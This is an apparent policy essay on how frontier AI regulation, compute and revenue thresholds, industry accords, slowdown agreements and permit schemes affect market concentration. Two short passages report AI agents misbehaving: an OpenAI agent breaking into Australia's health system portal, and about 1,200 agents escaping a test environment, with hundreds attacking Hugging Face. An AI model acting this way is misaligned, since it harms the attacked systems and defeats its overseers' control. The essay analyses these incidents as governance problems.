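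Congress is a bigger threat to the state laws than companies leaving. In the year to November 2026, the main federal attempts to override state laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, none of them a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). There was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

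The House bill that has drawn the most attention, the FRONTIER Act, also applies from 10^26 operations and varies its requirements with the size of the developer. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would leave more protective state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats take over both chambers in January, and it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

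The same two thresholds keep appearing in bills, even when earlier bills fail. Utah's HB 286 used 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue before it died in the state senate, after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Legislators seem to copy the thresholds because other legislators have already used them. This is easier for companies, but it isn't evidence that danger begins at 10^26 operations.

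### What covered developers get in return

These laws give the largest developers some influence, though not a vote. A large developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it would regard a model as dangerous, and New York can fine it for breaking that framework. The framework must also describe how the company takes account of "industry-consensus best practices". The legislatures of California and New York both noted that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. In effect, the established companies' practices became the legal standard, and a newcomer that grows large enough to be covered will have to write the kind of framework they already had.

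Large developers also get a regular private channel to officials. Every three months, they send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which is exempt from public records requests. There are good reasons for the exemption, since the summaries could help a thief or a hostile state, but it also prevents critics and smaller rivals from reading and contesting them. New York lets a developer request a different reporting schedule, which takes effect if the regulator agrees.

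Developers have a formal but weak role in deciding where thresholds are set. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, after consulting industry, academics, the open-source community and government. The legislature then decides. In the EU, Article 56 of the AI Act lets the authorities invite model developers to help draw up codes of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. About a thousand participants helped draft the first code. The European Commission gave model developers separate workshops with the independent experts who wrote it, so they had better access than most participants but no veto.

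A separate bill from the Illinois General Assembly would go further by treating a developer with a similar safety protocol as compliant if it entered into an agreement with a federal agency or accepted the EU's Article 56 requirements. If an agency had time to negotiate with only a few companies, access to officials would become a legal advantage. The largest developers can also gain influence through the voluntary accords they sign with governments.

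Anthropic supported SB 53, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations opposed it unless amended, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. These positions don't suggest that large technology companies wrote the law for their own benefit. Anthropic may have supported it because it thought the law was right, or because compliance would cost little for a company that already published its safety policy.

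### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that a training compute threshold is the wrong trigger and that the law should cover large developers as such. Ball joined the White House's science office after co-writing the paper. The paper's main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A later version of the bill would have covered only those models whose training compute also cost over $100 million.

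California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That month, OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to reason at length before answering. The model was much better than earlier ones at mathematics and programming, and it improved further with more computing power and time for each question. Training compute doesn't include the computing power used to answer questions. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. Whether SB 1047 would have covered o1 is disputed, but it almost certainly wouldn't have covered o1-mini.

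Training compute is also hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the work repeated when a training run fails and restarts. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations in the final run, 2 × 10^25 in failed runs and 2 × 10^25 to generate data. Its total is 7, 9 or 11 × 10^25, depending on what counts, and only the last exceeds the American threshold. Two states with identical statutes could therefore disagree about whether the same model is covered. The problem gets worse if models keep learning while customers use them, or if a covered model designs a more efficient successor that needs less compute than the threshold.

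The state laws count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run. This later training used to take about 1 per cent of a model's training compute, but Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates of 10 to 20 per cent by 2025. The laws' definition doesn't mention failed runs or artificial data.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject this for now, partly because a developer could then avoid regulation by not looking for such abilities. They also argue that any rule based on the traits of a single model would miss some dangers. For example, a company might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or run dozens of small models together as one powerful system.

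Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute therefore uses company spending as its threshold. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, where the intended or foreseeable result is a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason about as well as people, or better. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and a legislature could count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute test.

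Once a company is covered, the law could require it to disclose at regular intervals any major new abilities it has found in its systems, and to report between those disclosures whenever it makes a decision likely to increase its systems' abilities substantially. The law would then not need to define what counts as a "new model".

Companies might try to evade the rule by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few firms. Dangerous models may also spread to companies far below the $1 billion threshold. In that case, Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the largest developers to still need special rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else.

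Spending is not much easier to measure than compute. A company with cloud, advertising and AI businesses has to decide which engineers and chips count toward covered research, and only insiders know what it plans to spend. Lawyers could also dispute the "foreseeable aim" of a project at length. A developer that finds a much cheaper way to train would escape the billion-dollar test for the same reason that o1-mini would have escaped SB 1047. The proposal's main advantage is that it puts the whole company under supervision, including its small models, so a mistake in classifying one model matters much less.

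### Why keep a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can partly check it, and it has tended to rise with a model's abilities. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, then test those models to decide what precautions they need. The o1 example is a weaker objection to this kind of filter, provided regulators can add models that it misses, as they can in the EU.

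A compute threshold also covers developers that a revenue threshold misses. A laboratory with billions in investment and no product could train an extremely powerful model while having almost no revenue. Under the state laws, it would be a frontier developer from the day it began training, so it would have to report safety incidents. But it wouldn't have to publish a framework or, in Illinois, hire an auditor until its revenue exceeded $500 million in a calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it sooner.

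They also suggest a hybrid as a reasonable step towards their own scheme. Under the hybrid, one large model would bring the developer's wider activities under the law. SB 53 partly follows this approach. It regulates the company's security and internal governance, but the framework applies only to the company's *frontier* models. A successor to o1-mini could fall outside the framework even if the company's larger models were covered.

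### How the lines age and how companies can avoid them

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as chips get cheaper and developers buy more of them. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers above the EU's threshold, according to Rijo. Only a handful of models exceeded the American threshold in 2026, but Crowell & Moring report projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Unless legislators raised the threshold, a law aimed at frontier models would by 2030 also cover many models well behind the frontier.

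When a threshold imposes duties, this mostly wastes the time of regulators and companies. If crossing it gave developers votes instead, dozens could gain a vote without anyone deciding to admit them, and the early members would have a strong reason to raise the threshold to keep them out.

Compute thresholds are also easy to avoid for developers just above them. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer planning to use 1.05 × 10^26 could cut its training by 5 per cent and lose very little performance. A developer planning to use 5 × 10^26 would have to cut 80 per cent, which would probably hurt it far more than complying would. Avoidance should therefore be most common among developers some way behind the leaders.

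Staying below the revenue line is more expensive. Suppose crossing it costs a developer $5 million a year in staff, audits and fees, and the developer makes a profit of 20 cents on each extra dollar of sales. It needs $25 million in extra sales to cover the cost. If it expected its sales to level off between $500 million and $525 million, it would earn more by stopping at $500 million. A developer whose sales double every year passes through that range in less than a month, so it has little reason to stop. It might still delay a contract from December to January to put off the duties for a year.

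The rule on affiliates also prevents companies from avoiding the threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. A developer with $50 million in revenue would become "large" if a company with $1 billion took control of it. This slightly discourages small developers from selling control to a technology giant, which is a modest point in favour of thresholds as a way to limit concentration.

### Do thresholds entrench the largest developers?

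The best-known evidence on size thresholds comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. A company of that size must, for example, set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for collective layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. It found far more firms with just under 50 employees, and fewer with just over 50, than the otherwise smooth distribution of sizes would predict. Using this pattern and a model in which the best managers run the biggest firms, it estimated that the rules cost the same as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

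The total loss was 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Most of it came from firms that stayed too small or hired too little. Workers lost the most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained. This is evidence that a threshold can do a lot of economic damage without entrenching the biggest companies.

France's result applies only partly to AI. A French family firm can stay at 49 employees for decades, but a frontier developer that stops growing soon falls behind the frontier. The cost of the French rules also rose with each additional worker, while a safety framework costs about the same whether a developer earns $600 million or $60 billion. The smallest covered companies therefore bear the largest burden relative to their revenue.

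Studies of the GDPR, the EU's 2018 data protection law, are the usual evidence on the other side. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

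*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites and also found that Google gained market share, because it lost less business than its rivals. The effect on new products may have been larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones.

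The GDPR applies to companies of nearly every size, so these studies show what can happen when small companies face much the same fixed costs as large ones. They don't show that a law exempting small companies has the same effect, and if anything they support such an exemption. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high enough threshold reduces the pressure towards concentration, which seems right, though they don't measure it.

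AI laws that exempt small developers could still repeat one effect of the GDPR. Websites chose suppliers they thought were safe, and a hospital choosing an AI model may likewise prefer a developer with a published framework and a clean audit. Exempt developers might then have to buy audits the law does not require or lose the customer. The law would favour large developers through customers' choices, even though it imposed nothing on small ones.

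Estimates of what the AI laws cost are much weaker than the French evidence. *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (Laurer, Renda and Yeung, 2021) estimates that a new quality-management system costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. Even the upper figure is less than 0.1 per cent of $500 million in revenue. But the estimate covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and it costs more to test whether a frontier model could help with weapons.

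The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gives a much larger figure, claiming that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Under the group's own assumptions, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it provides almost no information about what SB 53 costs Anthropic or OpenAI.

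Keith reports that the group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also argues that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses most. This is plausible for the online safety laws he cited. It applies much less to the frontier laws, since California, New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds and a developer below both has no duties under these laws. New York and Illinois divide the regulator's costs "pro rata" among developers above the thresholds, but their statutes don't define the term. If ten developers shared a $10 million bill equally, the charge would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for one that earned $500 million and 0.002 per cent for one that earned $50 billion. Charging in proportion to revenue would remove the larger developer's advantage.

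### Duties and licences

Duties and licences can have opposite effects on concentration. If only A and B, which have 40 and 30 per cent of the compute in the earlier example, have to pay for audits, C and D gain a small cost advantage. But if training a frontier model requires a licence, and only A and B can afford the security, lawyers and testing needed to get one, C and D have to stop training frontier models. If A and B keep their relative sizes, their shares rise to 57 and 43 per cent, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 3,000 to about 5,100.

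New York's disclosure rule is closer to registration than to licensing. A large developer may not operate without a current disclosure statement, but the act does not give the regulator power to refuse a complete one. Small developers need not file. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule could apply to.

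The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, would require licences for auditors but wouldn't restrict who may train a model. The director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license "independent verification organizations", and large developers would have to hire one to audit them, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Penalties could reach $1 million a day (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The licensing system could create a small group of auditors who depend on a few developers for their income, and those developers might prefer lenient auditors.

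Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license developers working above a certain level of capability. The usual objection goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises, can happen without corruption. Officials who need to know whether a model is safe will rely heavily on the few companies that have built one, and some of the experts they hire will come from those companies. If those experts recommend the precautions they know, the standard for a licence will look much like what the licensed companies already do.

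Licensing may nevertheless be justified if a single badly run laboratory could cause a catastrophe, because fines come too late to prevent it. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for this possibility and mention nuclear power's continuous inspections and operating licences as the strictest form of developer regulation. The extra concentration is much easier to justify when the licence depends on a safety test that a small developer could pass and that someone other than the existing licence holders writes. Requiring a minimum size can't be justified this way, because owning more chips doesn't make a company more careful.

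## Agreements among the largest AI developers

The largest developers also make rules among themselves. They have set up a joint safety organisation, signed an accord with the US president and discussed slowing down together. Size affects which companies are invited into these arrangements, although votes are not weighted by compute. The invited companies may then set standards or limits that affect everyone else.

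### Who gets into the room

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to share safety research and good practice. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In their announcement, the founders required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and contribute to the Forum's joint work. They defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models and can do a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this definition would exclude a company whose models only matched the best existing one.

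These criteria contain no compute threshold, although a company could hardly meet the first one without a great deal of compute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety thresholds calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, because a threshold can miss small dangerous models and catch large harmless ones. The commitment criterion is even looser because the announcement gave no measure of how much commitment is enough.

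Three of the founders now want a body with more authority. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body would be modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies, by contrast, planned to do without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

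One of the authority's planned jobs is to decide how companies should report incidents. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that these companies have been slow to report their own incidents. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on 10 September. This delay is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set reporting deadlines.

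### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

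The signatories include all five developers whose compute use Epoch AI has estimated. Microsoft and Amazon, which own two of the largest data-centre fleets, did not sign. The list therefore matches who uses compute more closely than who owns it, though it also includes the main chip supplier. No Chinese developer signed.

IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the text. Each company would set up four layers of control:

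1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

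The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Görgen points out that no public authority receives the audit reports. A company could choose a lenient auditor and, if the report was still bad, show it only to its board without breaking the accord.

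*Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article, argues that every signatory already had such controls. If Congress later made them compulsory, which the accord mentions as a possibility, the six would already comply while smaller rivals paid to catch up. This worry is fair for medium-sized developers but weaker for small ones if Congress exempts them, as the state laws do. The meetings may matter even if Congress does not act, because California already requires large developers to address industry consensus in their frameworks, and six companies that meet regularly to agree on best practices are well placed to supply it.

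The accord may last simply because it requires the companies to give up so little. Its survival would therefore be almost no evidence that they would keep an agreement to give up something valuable.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Two weeks earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei had asked developers to make a much bigger sacrifice by slowing the growth of their models' abilities so that safety research could catch up. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly speeding up the development of their successors. The second was that in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

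His proposal has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic promised to do this on its own. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that reached a certain level of hacking ability would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could continue. The companies could also limit training compute, the kinds of training runs they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, the limits would extend to non-democratic countries, with international inspections.

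Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all welcomed the idea (The Business Times, *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*). AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law to cover a joint slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A lawsuit reported on 21 September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of having already made an illegal agreement at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

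Rival companies' statements of support for a limit are weak evidence that they would keep to it. The Business Times notes that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds at which their models would require caution, then moved them as competition grew. This supports Amodei's view that companies find it hard to be careful alone. It also suggests that they would break a joint promise if they suspected their rivals of cheating, so a slowdown would need some way to check that companies were complying.

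### Checking a slowdown by its compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a four-step plan to check how each company divides its compute between making models more capable and everything else.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job its chips run, in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry shows details such as who started the job, the type of chip, the time, and the model or data involved. The log also records whether customers' conversations feed back into training.
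2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips into one unit and estimates how much of its compute was idle. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate capabilities work from the rest. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models, and running models internally to help with any of these. Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
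3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its chip conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of around 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to come up.
4. **Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In their example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and about a fifth on serving customers. When it slows down, capabilities research falls to 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent. Its data centres stay busy and its revenue could rise, so slowing down this way is much easier to accept than switching off chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has a similar idea. Companies would move compute and staff out of automated AI research only if that research passed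 a set danger threshold. They could, for example, use them to serve users and build applications.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could withstand determined cheating. A company could do research on compute outside the log, or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had a strong incentive to cheat. This is an estimate for a proposed design, so it deserves less confidence than a measured error rate. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a declared 20 per cent for capabilities could be as much as 26 per cent, or almost a third more. For OpenAI, the difference would have been about 105,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. That would be enough for a lot of secret research, but it is much less than a cut from 66 to 20 per cent would move.

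Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later move them to documents where lying carries real liability, such as financial reports. The move seems essential, because California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the value of a lead in AI.

The bigger problem is that a limit on the share of compute loosens as the company grows. If its fleet tripled every year, as the world's stock roughly did in 2025, 20 per cent of the new fleet would equal 66 per cent of the old one after about 13 months, and the company would have as much research compute as it started with. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for research and development, which would not rise automatically with the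 number of chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with an even simpler option, a temporary government-ordered pause on improving frontier models. Companies could, for example, be required to use all their compute to run finished models. An auditor would then only need to check whether any training was happening, not measure how much.

Dean and Larsen include an appendix on limiting the scheme to frontier companies. This would spare small developers the expense of logging every job and leave auditors with only a few companies to visit. But the five largest developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The fewer companies the scheme covers, the more companies outside it could sell research to those inside. A narrow scheme would therefore need a rule like California's on affiliates, extended to contractors and rented data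 centres.

### Who gains from a limit

The effect on concentration depends on the form of the limit. Suppose developers A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units of compute. Their Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 3,800 |
| Everyone cuts 40% | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60 | 3,800 |
| Nobody may exceed 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 70 | about 3,370 |
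| Nobody may exceed 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | about 3,330 |

Suppose developers A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units of compute. An equal percentage cut leaves their shares unchanged, so the concentration index stays the same. Under a cap of 25 units, A loses half of its compute and C loses nothing, so C's share rises from 20 to about 29 per cent. A cap of 20 units removes as much compute as an equal 40 per cent cut, but leaves all three developers with equal amounts.

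Company A will therefore prefer the percentage cut and Company C the cap. A slowdown without A achieves little, so A has the stronger bargaining position, and the companies are more likely to agree on a rule that preserves their ranking. Dean and Larsen's method could verify either rule. If all companies initially devote the same share of their compute to capabilities research, limiting that share to 20 per cent has the same effect on their relative strength as the percentage cut.

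All three could also profit from the cut if it reduced how much they sold. If they sold 60 units instead of 100 and the price per unit rose by two-thirds, their revenue would stay the same and they would need fewer chips. A limit on research alone wouldn't produce this gain directly, because the companies could use the freed compute to serve customers. They would still save money on research they had been doing only to keep up with each other.

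### Permits, and who gets them

A regulator could set the limit instead of leaving it to the companies. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article from February 2026, Christoph suggests tradable permits like those in the European Union's carbon market. The regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute for them. Developers would need permits for the compute they used. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

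Riskier training runs would need more permits for the same amount of compute. For example, if independent evaluators gave a careful developer a multiplier of 0.8, a run of 10^26 operations would need permits for only 0.8 × 10^26. With a multiplier of 1.5, the same run would need permits for 1.5 × 10^26, nearly twice as many. Developers could therefore save money by improving their safety, but the evaluators would have a lot of power. A large company could afford more tests and better arguments for a low multiplier, even if it was no safer than a small one.

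If the regulator hands out the first 60 permits for free in proportion to past compute use, A gets 30, B gets 18 and C gets 12. A newcomer gets none and has to buy them from its competitors, who may prefer not to sell. If companies know in advance which year will count, they also have a reason to use more compute that year, so a rule meant to slow the race would speed it up just before taking effect. For example, if A raised its use from 50 to 60 units while the others' use stayed the same, it would get about 33 permits instead of 30.

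The EU carbon market, which began in 2005, gives some evidence on free permits. Governments at first gave companies most of their permits free, largely on the basis of past emissions. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006) that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60 to 100 per cent of the permits' value in electricity prices, although they had received most of the permits free. The companies could have sold the permits instead of using them, so they charged customers for the lost revenue. Since 2013, most power companies in the EU have had to buy their permits at auction.

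An auction gives the money to the public. Christoph would use it to pay for auditors and evaluation in countries that have few of them. A newcomer can also bid, which is better than having to ask A for permits. But the companies with the most cash or the cheapest loans can bid highest, and they may want permits to keep them from others. Suppose 10 permits would earn C a profit of 10. If keeping C out of the market is worth 12 to A, A will outbid C even if it has no use for the permits. The EU's experience is less informative here, because its market covers roughly 10,000 power stations and factories, and no single company could easily buy up the supply. In a market with five main bidders, one company might be able to. A limit on how many permits one company may hold would help and would work much like the cap in the table.

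The EU also issued too many permits at first, and their price crashed. It later tightened the limit, and the emissions covered have fallen by about 47 per cent, although cheaper renewable energy also contributed. AI regulators would find it just as hard to set the right limit, because compute is growing so quickly. They might also have less time to correct a mistake, since tightening the limit in the third year would not undo an accident in the first.

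### The cartel objection

Companies that agree to hold back their products are usually acting as a cartel, and cartels often claim to act in the public interest. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some of these agreements, including bare agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering whether they did any good. Courts judge others under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

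An agreement to slow AI development could count as a limit on output under antitrust law, and calling it a safety measure might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each decided separately how fast to develop AI.

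The government's antitrust officials hold a similar view. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. One template is the two agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which they told companies that sharing technical information about threats was generally allowed. That approach would cover a warning about a dangerous flaw in an AI model, but it offers little reassurance to companies that want to agree on release dates.

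Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. The Justice Department can provide this through business review letters, which tell a company whether the department intends to challenge its plans. The department reopened the programme in July 2026, but less than a month later it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, 2026). A letter is therefore an uncertain basis for an agreement meant to last for years, and it also doesn't stop customers from suing.

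The reply to the cartel objection is that a small group can act quickly. Among five companies, 10 pairs of rivals need to trust each other, compared with 66 pairs among 12 companies. An auditor can place staff inside five companies within months, long before governments could agree on a treaty. Speed is a persuasive reason to start with a few developers, particularly if the danger is close, but it doesn't justify letting them write the rules for everyone else or decide who may join later. The antitrust problem would mostly disappear if a government ordered the limit, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, but for a different reason, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe.

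### When an outsider catches up

Suppose A, B and C have made the 40 per cent cut and hold 60 units between them. D, which is outside the agreement, has 10 units and triples them every year. After a year, D has 30, as many as A. After two years, it has 90, more than the other three combined. The members would probably abandon the limit well before then.

The Institute for Progress put the American lead over China in AI at about six and a half months. If American developers halved their speed and Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would be gone in 13 months. Amodei's second step covers only democratic countries, so it would exclude Chinese developers. Holland & Knight note the tension between slowing down and staying ahead.

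This calculation probably overestimates the outsider's speed. China's developers have caught up partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, and they would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. The same applies to many developers of open models. But an outsider with enough chips and good researchers could still pass a group that had agreed to stop advancing.

The members could include a clause that releases them from the limit if an outsider comes close to catching up. Joining would then be less risky, but the limit would end just when there were more developers at the frontier to worry about. Their governments could instead restrict the outsider's access to chips, as the United States does with China. That may gain time, but it makes the outsider less likely to cooperate, and it works badly against a company that makes its own chips or buys them from another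 company that does.

They could also invite D to join, but they would have to agree on its allowance. Suppose D is willing to join after a year, when it has 30 units, and the group wants to return to a total of 60. If the allowances follow the original holdings of A, B and C, D gets nothing and will refuse. If they follow current holdings, everyone has to cut by a third, leaving A and D with 20 each, B with 12 and C with 8. A would then have given up 30 of its 50 units, while D would have doubled its compute by staying out for a year, which would give other companies a reason to delay joining.

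## Intelsat and the IMF: votes weighted by use and economic size

Governments have run international bodies with unequal votes for decades. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to own and operate the world's communications satellites, weighted votes by telephone traffic. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, weights votes by economic size. Both show how strong and weak states bargain over votes, and what happens when their relative strength changes.

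### Vote share and voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. If a decision needs more than 50 votes, and member A has 50, B has 49 and C has 1, three coalitions can pass it.

| Coalition | Votes | Members it can't lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

The Banzhaf index measures each member's power by how often its vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The last column shows five such cases, three for A and one each for B and C, so A has 60 per cent of the power and B and C have 20 per cent each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because either can give A the majority it needs.

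If the four developers with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the compute have votes in proportion and decide by simple majority, they hold about 42, 25, 25 and 8 per cent of the power. The third developer has as much power as the second, although it has only two-thirds as many chips. If the pass mark rises to 70 per cent, their shares of power become 50, 30, 10 and 10 per cent. The third developer loses more than half its power, although it has the same number of votes as before.

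The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is rarely true of governments. It also measures each member's share of power but not how easily the body can act. If A, B and C all had to agree, each would have a third of the power, but only one coalition could pass anything.

### How Intelsat set its votes

The United States could have built a satellite system alone in the early 1960s. It wanted a joint one to win prestige over the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes copying Intelsat for AGI. The negotiators used each country's international telephone traffic to estimate how much it would use the satellites. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to places like Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

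Each member's percentage, called its quota, set its number of votes, its share of the property and its share of the costs, which the founders estimated at $200 million.

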